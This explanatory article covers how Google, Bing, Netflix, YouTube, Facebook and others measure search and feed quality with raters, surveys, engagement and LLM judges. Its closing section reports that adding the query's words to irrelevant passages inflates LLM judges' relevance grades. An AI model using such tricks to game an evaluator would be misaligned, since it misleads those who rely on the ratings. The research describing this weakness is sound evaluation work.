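Google has published the number of tests it runs for several years. The 2016 figures below come from Search Engine Land's *Google launched more than 1,600 new changes in search last year*, the 2019 figures from Sullivan and the 2022 figures from Resoneo's *Google leak*, an analysis by a search consultancy. The 2023 figures come from Google's own page, where they were still the latest in July 2026.

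| Year | Search quality tests | Side-by-side tests | Live experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 130,336 | 18,015 | 9,800 |
| 2019 | 383,605 | 62,937 | more than 17,000 |
| 2022 | 894,660 | 148,038 | 13,280 |
| 2023 | 719,326 | 124,942 | 16,871 |

Google made 1,653 launches in 2016 and 4,781 in 2023. Between those years the number of quality tests grew more than fivefold, while live experiments grew by about 70%. In 2023 there were about 150 quality tests for every launch, but an engineer may test many versions of one idea, so this ratio doesn't show what share of ideas Google rejected. As Search Engine Roundtable points out, the launch totals also include changes to features and to the look of the page, not just to the ranking.

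### What an IS point is worth

Google hasn't published how it converts raters' grades into points on the 0 to 100 IS scale. Suppose, for illustration, that each result is worth up to 100 points and a query's score is the weighted average of its top five results, with the weights from Oard's slides (1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.20).

A query returns five pages. The first is clickbait worth 25 points, the second is a better page worth 75, and the other three are worth 50 each. The query scores 44.5. If the ranking change swaps the first two pages, the score rises to 55.5.

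Most changes affect few queries. If the clickbait change alters 300 of the 15,000 queries and raises their scores by 5 points on average, the IS score for the set rises by 300 × 5 / 15,000, or 0.1. The test can detect such a small gain because the scores of the other 14,700 queries don't change, so they add no noise. If the gains on the 300 queries typically differ from their average by about 20 points, the margin of error is roughly 0.05.

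To give the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia a sense of scale, Nayak estimated that removing Wikipedia from Google's index would lower the score by about half a point. Because the score is an average over all queries, a small drop can reflect large losses on some of them. Half a point on 15,000 queries is equivalent to 750 of them losing 10 points each while the rest lose nothing. Many searches don't need Wikipedia, and for others another decent page can take its place.

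An average can also hide poor results for one group of users. Google's plan for 2021 had a separate IS goal for emerging markets, which include India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria.

### When raters and users disagree

Suppose the clickbait change raises the IS score and wins the side-by-side test, but people in the live experiment click less. Google then has to decide whether to trust the ratings or the clicks. This conflict is to be expected because, as Nayak testified, page quality is "a little anticorrelated with clicks".

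Google argues that raters should be trusted because they open a page and look into who published it, while a user decides whether to click after seeing a headline. A company that launched whichever ranking changes won the most clicks would end up promoting clickbait.

But trusting the raters can also mean putting Google's idea of quality above its users' choices, because raters apply a definition of quality that Google wrote. A 2019 Google presentation warned that "performance that rocks metrics may not impress users", because users may have years of experience with a topic that raters have only a few minutes to grasp. When the government's lawyer put this to Nayak, he agreed that a high IS score might not mean better quality for users, but said that on average it seems to. Oard also quotes a 2021 internal document that told staff to treat IS as "an approximation of user utility" and look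 for real value to users.

The clickbait argument is sound, but if Google could use it whenever a change it liked lost clicks, no live experiment could count against the raters. A fairer test is to look at the pages that lost the clicks. The loss is a good sign if their headlines misled people, but if they were celebrity gossip with accurate headlines, users have lost something they wanted, whatever the raters think of it.

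Whether to follow raters or clicks also depends on the subject. Someone who clicks on a page about a cancer treatment usually can't tell whether the advice is right, so there is a strong case for following raters who have checked the source. Users can judge a joke or a recipe better than raters can.

A company can also ask searchers which results they prefer. In November 2025 Google showed some users two answers from AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, and asked which they preferred, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests A New Version Of AI Mode* (2025). The person who had the question then judges the answers explicitly. But the people who respond may be unrepresentative of users, and they may prefer a fluent answer without checking whether it is true. Google had used its raters and side-by-side tests on AI Overviews before launching them.

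### Whether higher IS scores lead people to search more

Nayak said that for a long time Google believed "almost as an article of faith" that raising IS made search more helpful. It eventually tested this by changing the quality of the results and measuring how much people used search afterwards, reasoning that people who find search helpful will come back more often and use it for more tasks.

Use of Google Search rose and fell with the IS score. Nayak called this remarkable because Google doesn't announce such changes and hardly anyone could say what had changed. The presentation included a figure for the effect of making results one IS point worse, but Google kept it out of the public record, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect was.

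Google's data scientists cautioned that the relationship was roughly a straight line over the range they tested but might not continue that way beyond it. If search became much worse, Google could lose far more traffic than the line predicts.

More searching doesn't always mean better results, because someone who has to rephrase a question three times also adds to the count. Google's dominance also complicates the measure, since people who are unhappy with the results may keep using the search engine that came with their phone. Counting how often people return on different days would give better evidence than counting searches, but Nayak's testimony doesn't give the exact measure.

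The study also does not settle the clickbait dispute. IS combines relevance with reliability, and Google has found that clicks conflict with page quality specifically. If use rose only because results became more relevant, the overall link with IS would look just as strong, even if demoting unreliable pages had no effect on use or reduced it. To settle the dispute, Google would have to change only the page quality of its results and follow users for months. Nayak said he thinks page quality is good in the long term, but he cited no such experiment.

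Google still points to growing use as a sign of quality. Reid (2025), who runs Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that people were happier with its AI features and searching more than ever. She was answering questions about whether those features take visitors away from websites. Growth in use is also weaker evidence than an experiment, because use can grow for many reasons.

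### Measuring Google against Bing

Google also uses ratings to compare itself with competitors. In April 2020 its head of search, Ben Gomes, listed tests on COVID queries as his top priority. Nayak replied that his team had compared Google with Bing side by side and was studying the queries where Google had lost.

To compare two search engines overall, Google collects both engines' results for a sample of queries and has raters judge them. Nayak put Google's usual lead at three to four IS points. Google's expert witness, Edward Fox, reported a lead of 3.924 points for March 2022, with a margin of error of 0.328. By Nayak's estimate, that lead would be nearly eight times the loss from removing Wikipedia.

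The margin of error covers only chance variation in the sample. It doesn't account for a method that consistently favours one side, which is what the trial dispute was about.

One objection was that raters had seen only the mobile layout. Fox couldn't say how large the gap would be on desktop computers, where a 2020 Google document had called the two search engines comparable.

Evidence from Microsoft supports both sides. Google's lawyer showed the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia a 2014 Microsoft presentation in which Bing had lost badly to Google in Microsoft's own side-by-side test on mobile. Microsoft blamed features "designed with mobile as an afterthought". The gap on phones in 2014 was therefore real, not a product of Google's ratings. But the presentation also reported that Bing's features scored lower on mobile than on desktop, while Google's scored higher. If layout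 still made such a difference in 2022, the 3.9 points apply only to phones, not to search as a whole.

A second objection concerned how Google collected Bing's pages. A Google document from July 2020 compared two methods that had given very different results. In one, a program copied whole results pages, but Bing didn't know where the user was, so Google looked much better. In the other, both search engines knew the location, but Google was at a disadvantage because it showed only plain links while Bing showed maps and listings.

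Fox reported that Google had since fixed its problems with collecting Bing's pages. Oard replied that he thought Fox meant a different problem, but acknowledged that he hadn't calculated how much the fault would change the 3.9 points. He hadn't calculated the effect of his other objections either, including that Google trains on IS ratings and Bing does not. The objections are good reasons to doubt the exact figure, but they don't provide a better one.

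Some evidence of a gap between Google and Bing doesn't depend on raters. Google checked how many of each search engine's results were in the other's index. Most of Bing's results were in Google's index, but a meaningful share of Google's were missing from Bing's, especially for long-tail queries. Bing can't show a page it hasn't indexed, though it may have another that is just as good.

Judge Mehta asked what a live experiment comparing the two would look like. Oard suggested retraining Google's systems on only as much user data as Bing has, then giving that version to one user in 20. If those users spent less time on the pages they opened, or abandoned Google, the missing data probably mattered. The experiment would measure the value of Google's data and avoid the raters' weaknesses, but it wouldn't show whether people prefer Google to Bing.

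Google can calculate an IS score for Bing because the two search engines' results pages look so similar. Nayak said Google can't do this for TikTok, where young people increasingly look for information, so it uses more qualitative comparisons instead.

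## Collecting feedback for recommendation systems

Recommendation systems choose much of what people see on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube, and they have no query to show raters what the user wants. A rater can tell whether a video about restoring a chair is well made, but not whether a particular stranger would enjoy it tonight. Two people of the same age in the same town may give opposite answers about whether they would enjoy it and both be right, so clearer guidelines wouldn't make them agree.

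Recommendation systems learn mostly from their own users. Companies started with star ratings and moved to clicks and watch time, which are far more plentiful. They later went back to asking users questions, because clicks and watch time didn't capture some things users cared about.

### Star ratings and the Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' star ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. The company released about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, that 480,000 customers had given to nearly 18,000 films. These ratings covered about 1% of the possible pairs of customer and film.

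Contestants in the Netflix Prize had to predict ratings that Netflix had withheld. To score an entry, Netflix squared each error, averaged the squares and took the square root. If a program predicts 4, 3 and 5 stars and the customer gives 5, 3 and 3, the errors are 1, 0 and 2 stars, and the score is √(5/3), or 1.29.

Many of the best entries used matrix factorisation, which gives every film and every customer a short list of numbers. For example, the first number might reflect violence and the second humour. A violent, humourless film could have the numbers 1.0 and −0.5, and a customer who dislikes violence and likes jokes could have −0.8 and 0.4. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives −0.8 − 0.2, or −1.0, so the program predicts one star less than the average rating. Nobody has to label the films, because the program adjusts all the numbers until its predictions fit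 the known ratings. It then uses the numbers to fill in the missing 99% of ratings.

A team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the Netflix Prize in 2009 by blending hundreds of models, which cut the error in predicted ratings from 0.9525 to 0.8567 stars. Netflix adopted some methods from earlier in the contest but never used the full winning system. Its engineers said in 2012 that the extra accuracy didn't seem to justify the work. By then many customers were streaming films, so Netflix could see what they started, finished and abandoned.

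Predicting star ratings is an imperfect test of a recommendation system. People mostly rate films they chose to watch, so the ratings contain little information about films they would never pick. The Netflix Prize's accuracy measure also counted an error on a film that Netflix would never recommend as heavily as an error on its top suggestion.

### Clicks, watch time and the return of surveys

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019), which describes YouTube's ranking system, points out that explicit feedback costs too much to collect at the scale a ranking model needs. Platforms therefore rely heavily on engagement.

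In a 2021 post, YouTube described how the signals it used for recommendations had changed. It realised in 2011 that a click didn't mean someone had watched the video. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on several promising titles and find only people in their bedrooms talking about the match. YouTube added watch time as a signal in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%.

Watch time is an imperfect measure of satisfaction, because people can spend an evening on videos they later regret. YouTube now asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent watching as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the recommendation algorithm had changed in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which YouTube gauged from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

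Unusually, Facebook paid people to rate their own feeds. The programme began in 2014 with 30 contract workers in an office park in Knoxville, Tennessee. By mid-2015 about 700 other reviewers around the United States were taking part, according to Time's *How a controversial feature grew into one of the most influential products*. Each day a typical panellist rated 60 posts from their own feed on a scale of 1 to 5, put the feed in the order they would have preferred, and wrote a paragraph explaining some of their choices. Facebook's engineers often read these explanations at their weekly meetings.

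Like search raters, the panellists were paid, but they didn't have to guess what a stranger wanted. However, a panellist's rating of a cousin's wedding photo is a poor guide to how anyone else would rate it. People paid to spend hours a day on Facebook may also read their feeds differently from everyone else.

Facebook later expanded the panel outside the United States and surveyed tens of thousands of ordinary users a day. Zhang and Chen (2016) announced in *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* that the feed would now rank posts by both the predicted chance that a person would like, click, comment on or share a post and the predicted chance that they would want to see it near the top of their feed.

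### Predicting the answer for everyone

A platform can't question people about every post, so it trains a model to predict what they would say. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a recent version for Reels, Facebook's short videos:

1. Meta chooses viewing sessions at random and asks how well the video just shown matches the viewer's interests, on a scale of 1 to 5.
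2. It weights the answers to correct for who saw the survey and who replied.
3. It turns each answer into a yes or a no, which loses detail but reduces noise.
4. It trains a small model to predict a yes from facts about the viewer and the video, and from predictions that the main ranking model already makes, such as the chance of a like.
5. The small model estimates the chance of a yes for each candidate video, and this estimate enters the ranking score beside predicted engagement.

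The fourth step lets Meta work with sparse data. Meta collects only thousands of answers a day, so most videos will never get one. The main model has already learned from a vast record of behaviour, so the small model only has to learn how the main model's predictions relate to people's answers. For instance, it might learn that people often answer no when the main model predicts a long watch but no like or share.

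The second step matters because few people answer surveys, and those who do are not typical users. Suppose a platform shows 1,000 surveys to heavy users and 1,000 to light users.

| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys shown | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Answers | 100 | 20 |
| "Yes" answers | 80 | 8 |

Of the 120 answers, 88 are yes, or 73%. To correct for non-response, the platform counts each heavy user's answer 10 times and each light user's 50 times. This gives 800 yes answers from heavy users and 400 from light users, out of a weighted total of 2,000, or 60%. The correction assumes that the light users who answered resemble those who didn't. If people mainly reply when a video has delighted or annoyed them, weighting by type of user won't fix the bias. Weighting also makes the result depend heavily on the 20 light users who answered.

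Even a good model predicts individual survey answers poorly. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms. Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual items, and one reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If half of all answers are yes and the model sorts items into a better and a worse half, a correlation of 0.2 means people would say yes to 60% of the better half and 40% of the worse half. Such predictions are unreliable for a single video, but they can noticeably improve a feed of hundreds.

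Meta's model also makes many mistakes. In offline tests, 63.2% of the videos it predicted to be good matches were, compared with 48.3% for Meta's earlier rules. In a live test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The better survey ratings are weak evidence of a benefit, since Meta trained the model to predict answers to the same kind of question. The rise in engagement is stronger evidence because it is a different measure. Meta also reports better user retention but gives no figure.

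### The weighted ranking score

A recommendation system's ranking score usually combines several predictions. In a simple version with one prediction of engagement and one of the survey answer, it is

score = *w*₁ × P(engages) + *w*₂ × P(says it was worth their time)

The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ determine how much each prediction counts. Suppose the system has to rank two videos, a furious argument about parking and a lesson on fixing a bicycle.

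| Video | P(engages) | P(worth their time) | Score with weights 1 and 0.2 | Score with weights 1 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking argument | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Bicycle lesson | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.55 |

The lesson video overtakes the argument video when the survey weight *w*₂ rises above one third, although the predictions for both videos stay the same. Whoever sets the weight at the company therefore decides which video ranks first, even if they have never seen either.

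Cunningham and colleagues report that a full ranking formula often has hundreds of extra terms and adjustments. YouTube's 2019 system multiplied its weighted predictions instead of adding them. With multiplication, a very low prediction on one measure greatly reduces the whole score, so a video that people watch for hours but almost never rate well is less likely to rank at the top.

That system predicted engagement, such as clicks and viewing time, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. Its engineers set the weights on these predictions by hand, aiming to do well on both. It also used a small side network to correct for position bias.

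The best weights for combining a recommendation system's predictions are hard to find from data. To learn which weights bring people back over the following year, a company would need many large, long experiments. Past records can mislead because heavy users differ from light ones in other ways. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at YouTube that learns how to combine the predictions to improve long-term satisfaction. This removes much of the manual tuning, but people still have to decide what counts as satisfaction.

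### Facebook's 2018 weights

Facebook's change to its News Feed in January 2018 shows how much the weights can matter. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and Facebook also said that passive viewing was bad for people's well-being. It adopted a measure called "meaningful social interactions" and arranged the feed to maximise it. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* gives the points from an internal note.

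| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP for an event | 15 |
| Comment, message or reshare that Facebook counted as significant | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that Facebook gave 5 points for a reply to an invitation and 30 for a significant RSVP, but the two accounts otherwise agree. Facebook reduced the total when the people involved weren't close, for example multiplying it by 0.3 for strangers.

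If interactions between friends count in full, a holiday photo with 100 likes earns 100 points and a post with four long comments earns 120. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five distinct words or similar units of text, so both congratulations and insults could easily qualify.

Before choosing these numbers, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 users in five countries about which kinds of interaction they found meaningful. This covered comments in general, and the note didn't mention asking people about the content of particular posts or comments. Someone who values comments from friends may still dislike the argument under a news story.

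The change slowed the fall in comments, but its effect on satisfaction is less clear. According to Hagey and Horwitz, Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. Yet Cunningham and colleagues cite a Facebook experiment from the same year in which the new ranking slightly increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction.

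There is stronger evidence that the weights changed what people posted. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook that it had shifted the party's posts from half negative to 80% negative because of the algorithm. Parties have a reason to blame Facebook for their own attacks, but Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints in Spain, Taiwan and India. BuzzFeed's chief executive also complained that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". Testing a ranking on a small share of users can miss this effect, because publishers have little reason to change their posts until the ranking reaches a large audience.

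Facebook changed the weights several times. In 2020 it reduced the boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, but only for civic and health information. When staff proposed extending the change, Mark Zuckerberg said he wouldn't launch it if it meant a material loss of "meaningful social interactions". That autumn Facebook planned to cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, having already reduced it to 1.5 points.

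### Where paid raters remain

Paid raters are still useful for questions whose answers don't depend on the viewer. YouTube gives the example of people who say they are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. These people click on the videos, watch them and rate them highly in surveys, so no weighting of those signals would demote the videos.

YouTube pays human evaluators to judge whether a video or channel is authoritative, or "borderline", meaning it comes close to breaking YouTube's rules. They follow published guidelines and consider the speaker's reputation and whether the video is misleading or could cause harm. Doctors and other experts help with health topics. YouTube trains a model on these judgements and applies it to every video, much as Google trains ranking models on search ratings.

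YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019, and reports that the time people in the US spent watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70%. This shows that the demotion greatly reduced the videos' audience, but it doesn't measure how often the evaluators or the model misjudged a video.

Raters also judge topic relevance. Pinterest, where people search for and save images, has used human judges to grade how well an image matches a search, on a five-level scale from highly relevant to highly irrelevant. A stranger can tell whether a picture shows a small blue kitchen without knowing whether the searcher will like it. Pinterest has also surveyed its users about matters of taste, and Social Media Today compares these surveys to Meta's.

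### Engagement and stated preference

Platforms need surveys mainly when what people engage with differs from what they say they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether the two differed on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 US users through a paid-task website. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

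The table shows how the engagement-based tweets differed from the newest ones. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much the newest tweets varied among themselves.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
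| Reader wants to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's ranking picked to the newest tweets. On politics, however, the ranking picked angrier tweets, and people preferred the newest ones. This suggests that engagement is a tolerable guide to what people want on many subjects but a bad one on politics, the subject that worries critics most.

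The researchers also simulated a feed made of the ten tweets each person had said they most wanted. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's feed. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by stated preference could therefore make feeds calmer but also more one-sided.

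The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so it may have had few civil tweets from the other political side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and no more one-sided. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the study measured their reactions to single tweets, not lasting changes in their opinions.

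Two field experiments published in 2026 followed people for longer. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied 4,965 active US users of X in 2023. According to Nature Asia, some people who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one engaged more and adopted more conservative policy priorities, while moving people the other way had little effect on their views. This may help explain why earlier experiments that only switched an algorithm off found so little effect. If the algorithm has already led someone to follow new political accounts, they still follow those accounts after it is switched off.

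In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five new ways of ranking feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment included 9,386 people and ran for six months around the 2024 US election. A control group kept the normal ranking. For everyone else, a browser extension applied one of the new rankings, for example by promoting posts that might appeal to both parties or adding reliable news.

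On average, the five new rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Time on X rose by 19 seconds a day, but time on Facebook fell by 22 seconds and on Reddit by 12. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. A feed that reduces hostility may therefore be neither the most engaging nor the most enjoyable. The effects might be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking itself, since the extension worked only on desktop computers and gave writers no reason to change what they posted.

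Neither experiment ranked posts by what users said they wanted. Meta's Reels test did, but Meta ran it and chose which results to publish.

There are also good reasons to trust behaviour over surveys. Watching a film takes two hours, so it is stronger evidence of interest than a survey answer that takes almost no effort. People who say they want documentaries may also be describing who they would like to be. Netflix found that customers gave worthy documentaries five stars and silly comedies three, but watched the comedies more. In 2017, it replaced star ratings with a thumbs up or down.

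Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had often found large differences between people's answers when asked whether they like a post and when asked whether it is "good for the world". On a five-point scale, most people choose 4 or 5, which is why YouTube once offered "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding" above a single "not good". A company can also try different wordings until it finds an innocent-sounding question that justifies demoting posts it already wanted to demote.

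These are good reasons not to rank by surveys alone, but clicks and viewing time are still not reliable signs of value. One way to choose between surveys and behaviour is to see which, when used for ranking, brings people back over the long term. Several platforms at the workshop said that at least one of their survey models predicted long-term retention, though others did not, and in 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this. Meta has since reported better retention on Reels, but it gave no figure, so this evidence is hard to weigh.

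The result of a test can depend on how long it runs. Facebook once removed some of its quality measures, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than everyone else, viewing about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active. Companies typically test a change for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it.

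## Using language models in place of human raters

Since late 2022, Microsoft has used large language models, alongside expert human raters, for most of the ratings behind Bing's offline quality measurements. A model used this way, called an LLM judge, receives a query, a result and instructions, and returns a grade, ideally the one a person would have given.

### Bing's method

For years Bing had relied on crowd workers, who could cover many languages but also brought biases, mistakes and some cheating. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, describe the method that took over much of this work:

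1. Bing collects careful judgements from real searchers. Employees and contractors tag results as good, neutral or bad during their ordinary searches, and the public sends feedback too. They judge at or near the time they need the answer, with the whole results page in view.
2. Engineers turn the tags into pairs in which the searcher preferred one result to the other. At the time of the paper Bing had about 2.5 million pairs, in about ten languages.
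3. They try different models and prompts, and keep the combination that agrees best with the searchers.
4. That combination then rates results in bulk.
5. Every week, trained assessors re-rate a sample of its recent work. The model also regularly re-rates a fixed set of queries, where any change is a warning that the system has changed.

The first step matters most because searchers' own judgements let Microsoft tell whether the model or the crowd workers are right when they disagree. If Microsoft had instead chosen the prompt that agreed best with crowd workers, it would have favoured one that reproduced their mistakes.

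The published comparison dates from 2023 and uses GPT-4. All figures except the times are relative to Bing's typical crowd workers.

| Source of ratings | Accuracy | Waiting time | Ratings in a given time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | +24% | Hours to days | 1/100 | 8 times |
| Best crowd workers, with close oversight | +19% | Hours to days | 1/15 | 5 times |
| Typical crowd workers | Baseline | Hours | 1 | 1 |
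| GPT-4 | +28% | Minutes to hours | 10 times | 1/20 |

A GPT-4 rating cost a hundredth as much as one from the best crowd workers, but its advantage in accuracy was much smaller. If typical crowd workers agreed with the searcher 60% of the time, employees would have done so 74% of the time and GPT-4 77%. The test also suited the model, because each query came with a description of what the searcher wanted. Thomas and colleagues expect less accurate ratings for ordinary logged queries, which lack such descriptions.

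Companies have since found that models much smaller than GPT-4 can rate search results after fine-tuning on human ratings. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (Wang, Whitworth and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model that rates 150,000 results in half an hour on one graphics processor. On a five-point scale, it gives the same grade as a person 73.7% of the time and is within one grade 91.7% of the time. Cheap ratings let Pinterest sample more queries and balance them by topic and popularity, which reduced the smallest change in relevance that its experiments could reliably detect from at least 1.3% to 0.25% or less.

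Apple found something similar in App Store search. *Scaling Search Relevance* (Christakopoulou, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared a fine-tuned model with one ten times its size that was given only a prompt and some examples. The fine-tuned model scored 0.80 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, and the larger model scored 0.38.

These small models are cheap partly because the companies had already paid for the human ratings. Pinterest's model was trained on about 2.6 million of them. A company without existing ratings has to buy them first or rely on a general model and a good prompt.

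General models are also getting cheaper. In September 2026, TypeSafe AI introduced Jev, which chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text and reportedly costs up to 100 times less to run than leading language models. Fernandes and Pereira (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, found that Jev matched the reference grade for 53% to 65% of query-document pairs, depending on the collection. Language models had produced the reference grades in two of the four collections, so those results partly measure agreement between models. In the other two, where experts had rated the documents, Jev's grades ranked the search systems in nearly the same order as the experts' grades did (Kendall's tau of 0.90 to 0.93).

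### What a judging prompt contains

Bing's production prompt is private, but researchers have built an open reproduction of the method called UMBRELA, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, print its prompt in full. It has four parts:

- *The scale.* A passage gets 0 if it has nothing to do with the query and 1 if it seems related but answers no part of it. It gets 2 if it contains at least a partial answer that may be unclear or buried in other material, and 3 if it is devoted to the query and answers at least part of it.
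- *The material.* The prompt gives the query and the passage.
- *The steps.* The model should consider what the searcher probably wanted, measure how well the passage matches that, measure how trustworthy the passage is, and weigh these to reach a final score.
- *The output.* The model must return a whole number without its reasoning.

A test of UMBRELA paired the query "what steps should individuals take to dispose of their electronic devices?" with a passage about recycling batteries and light bulbs. UMBRELA gave the passage a 3, while the human assessor marked it as not relevant. The searcher probably meant something like an old phone or laptop, so the match depends on whether batteries and bulbs count as electronic devices. If they do, the whole passage is about disposing of them and deserves a 3; otherwise, it is related at best. UMBRELA outputs only a number, so an auditor can't see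 which step led to the 3.

The wording of the prompt has a large effect. Thomas and colleagues tried 32 versions of a similar prompt on 3,000 query-document pairs from an older TREC collection. Asking for separate scores for topic and trustworthiness before the overall score raised kappa, the chance-corrected measure of agreement, by an average of 0.21. Telling the model it was a search quality rater lowered kappa by 0.04, and asking it to simulate several raters lowered it by 0.13.

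They then paraphrased the best prompt 42 times. Kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, and nothing in the wording explained why some versions did better than others. Even a small edit to a prompt therefore needs to be tested again against human ratings.

### The TREC 2024 comparison

Upadhyay and colleagues tested UMBRELA during TREC 2024. Old collections are a weaker test because a model may have seen their ratings in training. Nineteen teams, including the organisers, submitted 77 rankings for 301 recent queries from Bing's logs. The organisers pooled the top 20 passages from each ranking and had them rated in four ways.

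| Method | Queries | What NIST's assessors did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 27 | Rated the whole pool |
| Filtered | 29 | Rated only passages that UMBRELA hadn't marked 0, without seeing its grades |
| Post-edited | 30 | Rated the same kind of reduced pool, but saw UMBRELA's grades and could change them |
| Automatic | 301 | Nothing |

For the 27 queries that people rated in full, UMBRELA's ratings put the 77 rankings in much the same order as the assessors' ratings did. Tau was 0.89 for nDCG over the top 20 passages and 0.94 over the top 100. Voorhees's experiment with different human assessors had produced a tau of 0.94, though it used other systems and queries.

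Filtering cut the number of passages people had to rate by about 40%, but neither assisted method produced an order clearly closer to the manual one than UMBRELA's own. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that human help added cost without obvious benefit.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the test disadvantaged the assisted methods. UMBRELA and the manual assessors rated the same 27 queries, while each assisted method covered different ones, and changing the queries is enough to change the order. The study also had no second person assess the same queries, so it can't show whether UMBRELA disagreed with the first assessor more than another person would have.

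Some of the disagreements look like human mistakes. For the query "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast", an assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage, while UMBRELA gave it a 0.

### Ratings that are too generous

In the manual part of the TREC comparison, assessors scored 52% of the pooled passages as zero, while UMBRELA scored only 33% as zero. Smaller models can overrate passages much more often. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested four open models on two TREC collections and found that they rated 45% to 67% of passages higher than the assessors had, and only 5% to 12% lower.

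The older experiment by Thomas and colleagues seems to show the opposite, but the researchers chose a sample in which two-thirds of the documents were relevant, compared with about 6% in the full set of judged documents. In that sample, GPT-4 called 44% of the documents irrelevant, compared with 33% for TREC's assessors, and 94% of its "relevant" labels were right.

The published figures imply that GPT-4 accepted about 10% of the irrelevant documents and rejected about 21% of the relevant ones. If those rates held for the full set, it would have marked about 43,000 documents as relevant, compared with the assessors' 17,400, and only about a third of its "relevant" labels would have been correct. A model that marks too few documents as relevant in a balanced test can therefore mark too many in a full set, where most documents are irrelevant.

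Some models are too strict. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) found in *LLMs as Assessors* that GPT-4.1-mini rejected 39% of the relevant Wikipedia articles in one collection and 28% in another. A smaller Llama model accepted more than 90% of the relevant articles, but also about 70% of the irrelevant ones that search systems had ranked highly.

An LLM that rates documents too generously can still rank search systems correctly, as a strict human rater can. Fernandes and colleagues found that three LLMs rated Brazilian legal documents too high, but their ratings put 15 search systems in much the same order as the experts' ratings did when the systems were scored by nDCG and mean reciprocal rank. The order was less reliable for precision and recall, probably because precision gives a borderline document that the LLM marked relevant the same weight as an excellent one.

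Changing the prompt can reduce the problem a little. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, told models to adopt various personalities, and a disagreeable one matched human ratings most consistently. With DeepSeek-v3, kappa rose from 0.275 to 0.308 on one collection.

A company can't rely on a model's confidence to find inflated ratings. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the models were about as confident when they wrongly accepted a passage as when they rightly accepted one.

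### Repeated query words and misplaced highlights

Site owners could exploit a language model that rates passages higher for repeating the query's words. Alaofi and colleagues showed in 2024 that adding these words to an irrelevant passage can raise its rating. Yu and colleagues tested this again with their four models by adding one sentence to the start of passages that both people and the models had rated irrelevant.

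When the sentence was the query itself, such as "do goldfish grow", the model Gemma gave most of the passages the top grade. Mistral and Qwen were fairly resistant to this. A meaningless sentence containing the query's words also raised some ratings.

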